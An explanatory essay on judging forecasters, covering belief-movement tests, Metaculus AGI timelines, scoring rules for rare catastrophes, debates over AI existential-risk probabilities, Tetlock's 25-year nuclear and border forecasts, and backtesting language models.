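Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses. The chance starts at 0.25. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 0.5, and the second toss moves it to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

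Here is the calculation for an invented forecaster who gives six successive probabilities for the same event: 30%, 50%, 35%, 60%, 40% and 45%.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 0.0400 | −0.0400 |
| 50% to 35% | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 35% to 60% | 0.0625 | −0.0125 |
| 60% to 40% | 0.0400 | 0 |
| 40% to 45% | 0.0025 | −0.0075 |
| Total | 0.1675 | −0.0375 |

Although the forecaster has moved a good deal and is slightly less certain than at the start, one short series can't show that someone is irrational. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31. A swing of 20 percentage points adds only 0.04, so it would take more than 50 such swings to pass the proven limit. The limit applies even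 before the outcome is known, because later changes can only add to the movement.

Too little movement is even harder to detect. Suppose a rational forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening within ten years, at a constant hazard. If the decade stays quiet, her probability falls to zero in ten small steps, with a total movement of only 0.026, about a tenth of the expected 0.25. So half the time she will seem to update too little, even though she has updated correctly. Her expected movement is still 0.25 because her probability jumps sharply in the decades when the event happens.

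The test needs many forecasts to be useful. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest relying on the average only when total movement is at least 3. They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made almost 600,000 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, which suggests a lasting habit. Careless reporting could explain the excess only if people who believed 50% typically misreported it by about 13 percentage points, which seems too large an error. Forecasts from a baseball website's algorithm for predicting winners moved about 7% too little.

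A forecaster can pass this test with a bad forecast. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people who started at 60% when the right figure was 50%, and then updated correctly, failed only 5 or 6% of the time, about as often as perfect forecasters. People who overlook a piece of evidence altogether also pass, because their probabilities look like those of someone who never received it. Different mistakes can also offset each other. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in a later experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who follows AI news closely may make both mistakes in the same year and show a normal total.

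### Metaculus's moving dates

The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) moved 16 months later in 11 months, then almost a year earlier in the next three. At the end of August 2025, the median was 19 April 2027. It was October 2027 two months later, and 23 August 2028 by late July 2026. On 26 October 2026, it was 3 September 2027.

A median date should move later as time passes without the event, so the move to 2028 doesn't necessarily show a loss of confidence. Forecaster A assumes a constant hazard, so A's median is always five years away and moves a year later every year. The Metaculus forecast of August 2025 gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance to dates before 5 June 2030. Interpolating between those figures puts about 36% of the probability before late July 2026. If no qualifying system had appeared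 by then, the median of the remaining probability was around spring 2029. The actual median was August 2028, which is earlier, so the forecasters may have found the year's news mildly encouraging. Waiting can't explain the return to 2027, which must have another cause, such as new evidence or a change in who was forecasting.

The lower quartile of the October 2026 forecast, the date before which forecasters put 25% of the probability, was 23 September 2026, already a month in the past. This can make sense because, under the rules of Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, the official date is the day when someone first publicly describes a system that judges later accept. Forecasters may therefore reasonably suspect that a qualifying system already exists.

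The pending score is provisional because the judges may later accept a system that appeared before the scoring date. If nothing had qualified by 26 October 2026, the August 2025 forecast, which gave that outcome a probability S of about 0.6, had a log score of about 0.5. A rival who had ruled out everything before 2027 was ahead by a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 to 1. If the judges then accept a system from spring 2026, the rival's log score will be infinitely bad, because the rival gave that date zero probability.

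Forecasts on related questions can also seem inconsistent. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected 28.1 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the first "general AI system", 8 November 2030. It seems strange for superintelligence to come before a general AI system. An older set of Metaculus answers had the same problem, with a gap of about 15 months.

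But medians don't add the way averages do. If two successive waits each have a constant hazard and a median of two years, their combined median is about 4.8 years, not four. The Metaculus waits are very uncertain, with a middle half running from 8 to 117 months for the step to superintelligence, so this effect could easily account for a ten-month gap. The two questions also have different criteria, and only 357 people answered the one on superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. The mismatch is a reason to ask forecasters for their full distributions, but it doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly.

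The belief-movement test can't use median dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that even wild swings in a series of expected values can be normal for a rational forecaster, unless we know how uncertain the forecaster was at the start. Dates have no fixed scale like the one from 0 to 1, so we have to follow the probability of a single claim instead. For "weakly general AI by 19 April 2027", the probability was 50% in August 2025 and, by interpolation, about 40% in October 2026. The movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.01, but this match is uninformative because the two are equal for any single step from 50%. Even if the probability had dipped to 25% in July 2026, the total movement would be 0.085, far below the 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend. The median also comes from a changing crowd, so it is not one person's belief.

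Newer evidence has probably made the October figures out of date. On 5 November METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important data. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, then moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks many people who revised their dates after the report should have done so months earlier. Even with Lifland's full probabilities, the movement test couldn't show whether he revised too late, because a forecaster who updates on several months of evidence at once passes as easily as one who updates every week.

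## How much a short record of rare events can show

Forecasters A and B gave yearly hazards of 12.9% and 2.7%. Even with a gap this large, it would take 27 years without an event for the record to favour B by 20 to 1. Catastrophes are usually less probable than this, so reaching those odds usually takes longer.

Suppose Dan thinks that a certain catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and Eve thinks the chance is 5%. Dan gave a quiet year a probability of 0.99 and Eve gave it 0.95, so each quiet year multiplies the odds in Dan's favour by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. The number of quiet years needed for odds of 20 to 1 is

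n = ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.95) = 2.996 / 0.0412 = 72.6,

or about 73 years. At that point, someone who began undecided between Dan and Eve should be 95% sure of Dan. If the catastrophe happens, it multiplies the odds in Eve's favour by 0.05/0.01, or 5, which cancels 39 quiet years.

| Record | Odds |
|---|---|
| 10 years, no catastrophe | 1.5 to 1 for Dan |
| 30 years, no catastrophe | 3.4 to 1 for Dan |
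| 30 years, one catastrophe | 1.5 to 1 for Eve |
| 73 years, no catastrophe | 20 to 1 for Dan |
| 73 years, one catastrophe | 3.9 to 1 for Dan |

Even if Dan is exactly right, the chance of 73 years without a catastrophe is only 48%. When both yearly probabilities are small, the number of quiet years needed is roughly 3 divided by the difference between them. If Dan and Eve had said 0.1% and 0.5%, they would need almost 750 years.

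The disagreement looks trivial under the Brier score in a quiet year, when Dan scores 0.0001 and Eve scores 0.0025. In a year with a catastrophe, Dan scores 0.98 and Eve scores 0.90, and Dan needs about 32 quiet years to make up the difference. The gap between their average scores is 0.0024 after either one quiet year or 73, so a reader who sees only the averages can't tell how strong the evidence is.

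### The expected wait

The figure of 73 years holds only if no catastrophe occurs, but one may occur even if Dan is right. To allow for that, we need the average evidence that a year provides for the true probability over the false one. Statisticians call this average the relative entropy, and they measure it in logarithms of odds so that the evidence from different years can be added together.

If Dan's 1% is true, 99 years in 100 add 0.0412 to his side, and one year in 100 takes away ln 5, or 1.609. The average is

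0.99 × 0.0412 − 0.01 × 1.609 = 0.0247 per year.

Dividing ln 20 by 0.0247 gives 121 years. If Eve's 5% is true, the average evidence in her favour is 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 = 0.0413 per year, so she needs about 73 years.

Luck still matters after 121 years. If Dan is right, there is a 30% chance of no catastrophe in that time, which would put the odds at 147 to 1 in his favour. There is a 36% chance of exactly one, which would put them at 28 to 1, and a 34% chance of two or more, which would put them at about 5 to 1 at best.

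### Why "nothing will happen" leads the table

Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), points out that predicting no change works well until something suddenly changes. He imagines a world with a 2% risk of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe. If that is the risk each year, the average wait for the first catastrophe is 50 years. Until it happens, people who say roughly 0% have a better track record than people who correctly say 2%.

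Under the Brier score, someone who says 0% every year can stay ahead of the 2% forecaster even after the catastrophe happens. The 2% forecaster falls behind by 0.0004 each quiet year and regains 0.0396 when the catastrophe comes, which makes up for 99 quiet years. If the true risk is 2% a year, there is a 13% chance that the first 100 years are all quiet, which is long enough for the 0% forecaster to keep the lead. The log score gives a 0% forecast an infinite penalty, but only once the event occurs. Rankings compiled in quiet times therefore favour people who dismiss rare risks, whatever their reasons.

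### Many questions, little evidence

Forecasting the same event in many countries at once should shorten the wait. If Dan and Eve put the chance of a banking crisis at 1% and 5% in each of 100 countries, and crises in different countries were independent, the expected wait for odds of 20 to 1 would fall from 121 years to just over one.

But banking crises spread from country to country. If every pair of n outcomes has a correlation of r, they provide about as much information on the average rate as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent outcomes. With 100 countries and a correlation of 0.1, the equivalent is about 9 independent outcomes, and the expected wait is roughly 13 years. At that correlation, adding more countries cannot raise the effective number above 10.

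Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* (2024) describes 15 questions about which countries would confirm infections with a strain of the mpox virus before 2025. If the virus spread, many answers would be yes, and if it stayed contained, most would be no. Metaculus proposes giving correlated questions like these less weight. In a group of N logically linked questions, such as whether a number will exceed 1, 2 or 3, each gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three logically linked questions therefore count as 1.5 independent ones, and 64 count as about six. The weights for questions that are similar but not logically linked are a matter of judgment.

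When Metaculus applied the weights to a 2024 tournament for AI forecasting programs, one program rose from 13th to 6th place, and another fell from 18th to 36th although it had answered over 100 questions. Metaculus took these changes as a sign of how much luck remains after 100 questions.

Luck matters even when the questions are independent. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) models a tournament of 100 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. A forecaster who knows every true probability has an expected Brier score of about 0.17, with a standard deviation of almost 0.02 from chance alone. About half of those questions turn out "yes", a far larger share than in any list of possible catastrophes.

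### The forecaster's dilemma

Quiet periods make people who dismiss risks look better at forecasting than they are, but people often check forecasts only after a disaster, which favors alarmists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting choice: a forecaster can be honest and look foolish when disaster strikes, or can predict disaster every time. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, commentators credited the economists who had predicted it with superior ability. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. A higher court acquitted them in 2015.

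Suppose Fay joins Dan and Eve and gives the catastrophe a 90% chance every year. One catastrophe happens in 100 years.

| | Yearly forecast | Brier score, catastrophe year only | Average Brier score, all 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 1% | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| Eve | 5% | 0.903 | 0.012 |
| Fay | 90% | 0.010 | 0.802 |

Someone who looks only at the year of the catastrophe will conclude that Fay is brilliant, although she raised 99 false alarms.

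Lerch and colleagues produced the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, which had a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew everything that could be known about each outcome in advance. An "extremist" had the same knowledge but added 2.5 to every forecast. Across all outcomes, the informed forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. The reversal disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, so it is mainly a problem in hard-to-predict subjects such as earthquakes and the economy.

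Scoring only extreme outcomes also changed the ranking of real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. For the current quarter, a model whose coefficients could change over time had a better log score than a model with fixed coefficients (0.83 against 1.04, where lower is better). When Lerch and colleagues scored only the weakest tenth or so of quarters, the model with fixed coefficients scored better, 1.63 against 2.02. For inflation, scoring only the highest quarters produced the implausible result that all four models forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

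Leaving out forecasts for quiet years biases an evaluation, so every forecast needs to be scored. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that separating cases by outcome is enough to bias the results. Cases can still be grouped by forecast, as in a calibration check, without this problem.

People who care mostly about extremes can use a weighted score. They ask for the probability that deaths will exceed each of several high levels, such as 10,000 and 100,000, and score every answer each year, whether or not anyone dies. In the simulation, the informed forecaster moved back ahead of the extremist on a score of this kind, with 0.018 against 0.575. However, if the record contains few or no extremes, the weighted score favours whoever gave them the lowest probability, so a forecast that nothing will happen ranks first again.

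### When the argument may be wrong

Some forecasters calculate a tiny probability from a theory because they have no record to use. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

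A report might put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, multiplying the two gives one in a million. The reader's estimate should therefore be about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of that estimate comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

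A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

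One safety argument for a particle collider put the risk of converting the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so fixing a flaw can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it.

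The hardest term to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Refuting a safety argument only removes a reason for confidence, so readers return to the estimate they held before they heard it. That estimate may be close to zero if nobody has suggested how the catastrophe could happen. Having several independent arguments also helps, because if two of them each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

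This correction matters much less for larger probabilities. If there is a 10% chance that Dan's reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is Eve's 5%, his forecast should rise from 1% to 1.4%. Someone who said one in a million and made the same allowance would have to raise their forecast to about 1 in 200.

### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Its first reason is that no precedent exists that could supply a base rate. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and estimates from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion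 Tournament differed by a factor of at least 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that track records can show whose judgment to trust. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly, but G never reports a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% likely to get a better log score than G, and around a trillion to be 95% likely to get a better Brier score.

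Those numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, they would score the same on every question with a true probability above 1%, and that luck would cancel. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 shared questions would then be enough to tell them apart under either score, including about 1,000 with true probabilities below 1%. An insurer could collect that many and so detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

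Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be tested on a thousand independent cases, though, and here the comparison of Dan and Eve supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance by 2100, another gives it 10%, and none has happened by then, the evidence favours the lower figure by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. The years without a catastrophe so far are even weaker evidence if both forecasters expected the danger to begin only with much more powerful systems.

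Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because the log score's heavy penalty for dismissing a real danger should push an unsure forecaster toward the higher end of their range. But they also note that the best report under a proper score is the mean of the range. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 1% and 5% should report 3%. With equal weight on one in a million and 1%, the mean is about 0.5%, which is near the top of the range on a log scale. Expected loss also depends on the mean, so reporting it is not a distortion.

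A common reply is that decisions require a probability, whether or not anyone writes it down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a probability judgment when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

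Some choices depend more on the exact probability than others. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a catastrophe costing $500 billion. On expected cost, it is worth buying if the yearly risk is above 0.2%, so Dan and Eve both want it. A government that refuses because nobody knows the risk is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%. If the safeguard costs $15 billion a year, the break-even risk is 3%. Dan and Eve then disagree, and the record is unlikely to show who is right in their lifetimes. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That supports buying the safeguard at $1 billion but doesn't settle whether to buy it at $15 billion.

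Another reply is that a probability isn't necessarily arbitrary just because it can't be verified. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends giving probabilities to events that don't repeat and are hard to model, such as a landing on Mars before 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree in principle. Evidence can rule out some figures even when it can't select one. For example, nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025. If the yearly risk had been a constant 5%, the chance of such a run would have been only 1.7%, compared with 45% if the risk had been 1%. But the same record is hardly enough to distinguish 1% from 0.5%. We have no comparable record for AI catastrophe, so the case that its probability estimates aren't arbitrary depends on the reasons behind them.

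Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is political. They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. The sample-size calculation shows that requiring proof from track records would block action against any rare risk, however large, that has no close precedents. It doesn't settle who should carry the burden of proof.

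### Probability and size of loss

Even a perfectly calibrated probability of catastrophe leaves out how bad the catastrophe would be. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish yes-or-no predictions from real exposures, where the size of the loss can vary. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates this with a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, the bet makes sense because the average change is a fall of 2.3%.

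Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, express the difference in a formula. Let P(x) be the probability that a loss exceeds x. The expected loss from events larger than a threshold K is

K × P(K) + the integral of P(x) from K upwards.

The first term counts each disaster above the threshold as if it only just reached it, and the integral adds the deaths beyond the threshold. Suppose two kinds of disaster each have a 1% yearly chance of killing more than a million people. Above that threshold, the probability of more than x deaths falls in proportion to 1/x³ for the first kind and 1/x^1.1 for the second, which therefore has the fatter tail. The first term is 10,000 expected deaths a year for both. The integral adds 5,000 for the first kind and 100,000 for the second, for totals of 15,000 and 110,000. A forecaster who says 1% for both gets the same expected Brier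 score on each, although the second kind kills about seven times as many people on average.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that skill at yes-or-no forecasts provides no information about expected losses when tails are fat. They put the tail exponent for wars and pandemics below 1, which would make the expected loss infinite. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the expected number is finite, but the largest possible events dominate it.

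The exchange began when Taleb and two co-authors called forecasting tournaments a masquerade. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the tournaments never aimed to measure extreme risks. The organisers chose questions about events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, but they say nobody knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping. They also argue that governments need probabilities to decide which precautions to take, because no government can prepare for every disaster someone imagines.

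Their own illustration shows how hard rare events are to predict, even for skilled forecasters. A superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, can catch 84% of events while raising false alarms in 50% of the other cases. To catch as many, an ordinary forecaster has to accept false alarms in 67%. If the same skill carried over to a catastrophe with a 1% yearly risk, 1,000 years would contain about 10 catastrophes. The superforecaster would catch about eight of them and raise 495 false alarms, compared with 663 for the ordinary forecaster. Despite this improvement, fewer than 2% of the superforecaster's alarms would be correct.

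Dan and Eve's disagreement changes the expected loss by a factor of five, and switching between the two tails changes it by a factor of about seven, so a government needs to know about both. The shape of the tail is no easier to learn from a short record, because one or two catastrophes give only one or two sizes to compare. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model on smaller, more common disasters of the same kind. This works for asteroids because the physics connects small impacts with large ones, but nobody has yet shown that small AI accidents are related to large ones in a similar way.

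## Testing against simple baselines and old forecasts

Once-a-century disasters happen too rarely for us to rank forecasters by them, but some long-range questions are about more common events. If one in ten of those events happens within 25 years, a few dozen questions can begin to show who is skilled. Measuring skill also requires a baseline, a simple rule that forecasters have to beat, and most of the old exercises in the Open Philanthropy review had none.

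### Choosing a baseline

A forecast of "no change" suits things that mostly stay as they are, such as borders. A base rate suits events that forecasters can count across similar cases, and a trend suits a quantity that has risen or fallen steadily for years. Economists call rules like these naive models.

The 1972 forecast of 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000 was 10 above the measured figure of about 370, but it beat two simple baselines. Assuming no change from the 1972 level of about 327 gives a miss of 43. Extending the previous ten years' rise of about 9 to 2000 gives about 353, a miss of 17.

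A skill score expresses the comparison as one number:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score) / (baseline's average score).

A perfect forecast gets 1, one that matches the baseline gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative number. With squared errors as the score, the carbon dioxide forecast has a skill of 0.95 against "no change" and 0.65 against the trend. The second figure is fairer because anyone in 1972 could have drawn the trend line. In general, the right baseline is the best simple rule available at the time.

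For yes-or-no questions, the baselines' Brier scores depend only on b, the share of events that happen. "No change" (a forecast of 0% every time) scores b, and forecasting the base rate every time scores b(1 − b). When 12% of events happen, the scores are 0.12 and 0.106. When 1% happen, they are almost the same, at 0.0100 and 0.0099.

Skill scores can also reward dishonest forecasts if the scorer computes one for each question and then averages them. Suppose the baseline is 10% and the forecaster agrees with it. If the event doesn't happen, the baseline's Brier score is only 0.01, and dividing by such a small number magnifies the forecaster's error. The forecaster then maximizes their expected skill score by reporting about 0.14% instead of the 10% they believe. The scorer should average the forecaster's and the baseline's Brier scores across questions first, then divide one average by the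 other.

Averaging scores across common and rare events can also hide skill at forecasting the rare ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster answers every rare-event question perfectly but says 50% on all the others, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another forecasts the 5% base rate on every rare-event question but cuts the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, so it averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. If skill is scored separately for each half, the first forecaster scores 1 on the rare events and the second scores 0.

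### A base rate known only afterwards

People often calculate the base rate from the same outcomes that they use to score the forecasters, so the baseline uses information that nobody had when the forecasts were made. If a share b of the events happen, a forecaster who gives every event a probability of f scores worse than this baseline by (f − b)². The baseline's advantage is small if people could have guessed b fairly well beforehand, and large otherwise.

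In 1988, no country had declared itself a nuclear power since 1964, which suggested a low rate for the future, but President Kennedy's 1963 projection of 25 or more nuclear states suggested a higher one. The actual 25-year rate in the study by Tetlock and colleagues was 12%. Always guessing 12% would have scored 0.105, where lower is better, compared with 0.110 for always guessing 5% and 0.184 for always guessing 40%. The 12% baseline uses a rate known only in hindsight, so a forecaster who beats it has done well, and one who narrowly loses to it may still have some skill.

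### Twenty-five years of nuclear and border forecasts

Tetlock and colleagues collected forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and these are the best test so far of long-range forecasting skill. Both groups gave the probability that each country on a list would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes by secession, force or negotiation that at least one other state would recognise. The researchers wanted subjects that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of the events happening over 25 years.

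They compared the forecasters with a prediction of "no change" and with the base rate known afterwards. The table gives Brier scores, and its last column gives the specialists' skill relative to that base rate. The skill figures are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places.

| Questions | Came true | No change | Base rate | Other forecasters | Specialists | Specialists' skill |
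|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 1 of 42 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | about 0 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 4 of 42 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 5 of 42 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Borders, 5 years | 4 of 40 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Borders, 10 years | 5 of 40 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Borders, 25 years | 9 of 40 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

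Being a specialist helped on nuclear weapons and made no clear difference on borders. Everyone's skill on borders had nearly gone by 25 years.

Percentages of correct answers make the forecasts look better. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast treats the fact that over 90% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50% as a sign of good forecasting. On nuclear weapons, the figures were 96% for specialists and 94% for the others, but someone who always said "no" would have been right about 92% of the time. Forecasts above 50% are more informative because they identify particular countries. Among these, 23% of the specialists' forecasts and 45% of the others' were wrong.

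The five nuclear successes also come from only three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and the researchers count Pakistan and North Korea twice because both groups answered questions about them. These three countries account for about half of the specialists' lead at 25 years, by a rough calculation from the published averages and their spread. The researchers estimate that an overall lead this large would arise by chance less than 1 time in 1,000. But in that test they treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate evidence, although many of them share the same outcome.

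The five-year result is weaker still. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report in a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, that acting whenever a specialist said 30% or more would have caught 82% of the nuclear declarations within five years, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. The only such declaration was Pakistan's, in the 1997 questions, so the 82% means that nine of the eleven specialists gave Pakistan at least 30%.

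There were few specialists, and they identified themselves as such. In 1988, four people agreed that they had spent a good part of their career on nuclear weapons. In 1997, eleven reported expertise in proliferation and nine in borders, on a scale whose top two points were for people who had written on the subject. They all worked quickly, covering about one country a minute.

Because the answer scale went up in steps of 10%, forecasters also had to round any belief below 5% down to zero. This hardly affected the Brier score, since someone who believed 4% and answered 0% worsened their expected score by only 0.0016. But forecasters had to give the same answer for a 4% risk and a 0.1% risk, so the study can't show whether anyone was good at judging very small probabilities.

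Specialists may have done better on nuclear weapons because the subject follows more regular rules. According to the follow-up, the political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when causes are regular, but not so regular that outsiders can see the pattern too. A bomb requires particular materials, engineering and political decisions, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Poast adds that outsiders overestimate how easy a bomb is to build. These explanations fit the results but were proposed after the results were known, so they need to be tested on new questions.

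Tetlock and colleagues also tried to project accuracy beyond 25 years by fitting a curve to the Brier scores at 5, 10 and 25 years. On this projection, just after year 50, border forecasts become as bad as saying 50% every time, while nuclear specialists still do better than that after a century. The curve is a poor guide that far ahead because it eventually rises to 1, the worst possible score, although a forecaster who knows nothing can always get 0.25 by saying 50%.

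The study shows that long-range skill is possible. Some people could tell, up to 25 years ahead, which countries on a list of suspects were likely to declare nuclear weapons, and both groups' forecasts about borders beat a simple base rate for at least ten years. The study doesn't show that experts can forecast the distant future in general. The researchers say they posed easy questions in a placid period of history, and they chose subjects with known causes and earlier examples to learn from.

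### Should near misses count?

What happens in history is partly luck, so Tetlock and colleagues also scored the forecasts against events that nearly happened. In 2022 they informally asked colleagues which alternative histories since 1997 were at least moderately plausible, covering both countries that got nuclear weapons but might not have and countries that didn't but might have. The only one anyone identified was Iran getting nuclear weapons.

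These were the average 25-year forecasts for some of the countries, combining the 1988 and 1997 groups:

| Country | Specialists | Other forecasters | Declared nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | no |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | no |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | no |

If we treat each group's average as a single forecast, the specialists did worse on Iran, scoring 0.27 to the others' 0.21. If Iran had built a bomb, they would have done better, scoring 0.23 to the others' 0.29. Across all the questions, rescoring Iran as a nuclear state slightly increased the specialists' lead. Their lead shrank from 0.03 to 0.02 when the researchers imagined that Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Libya had followed Iran. An imaginary nuclear war made the specialists look worse because they had given it a lower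 probability than the others did.

The forecast closer to the true probability has the better expected Brier score, and the midpoint between the specialists' 52% and the others' 46% is 49%. A scorer should therefore credit the specialists if they think the chance of an Iranian bomb was above 49%, and the others if they think it was lower. So to decide how much the near miss counts, the scorer has to estimate the same probability that the forecasters disagreed about.

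Near misses are useful for checking how much a ranking depends on one event, but they shouldn't change the score. If forecasters could claim credit for near misses, they would find one to excuse almost every mistake. Disputes about what happened are different, because a scorer can settle them using the resolution criteria. For example, counting the disputed border between China and India as changed worsened the 25-year border scores of both groups from 0.15 to 0.17.

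A forecast whose condition was never met shouldn't earn credit either. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to major war, but a footnote made this conditional on the end of NATO, the Western military alliance. NATO expanded instead, and Poast concludes that the forecast "was actually quite accurate". It's fairer to call it untested, because Europe's history with NATO can't show what would have happened without it.

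### Running a method on the past

Building a track record can take 25 years, so researchers often test a method on events that have already happened. In a backtest, the method forecasts what followed some past date, using only the information available at that date. For example, a researcher can estimate an economic model's equations from data up to 1990, forecast 1991, add the data for 1991 and repeat.

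The result is meaningful only if no information about the outcome leaks into the forecast. Even old statistics can contain information added later. The energy company Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the figures that investors saw at the time. A researcher who downloads Enron's "1999 earnings" today may be giving the method information from 2002.

Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are especially hard to backtest because they are trained on huge amounts of text that may describe the outcomes. A model's stated knowledge cutoff doesn't reliably rule this out, since developers publish it to warn users about outdated answers, not to separate training data from test data. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met President Xi that year. It gave no date. After they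 told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a lucky guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a November meeting.

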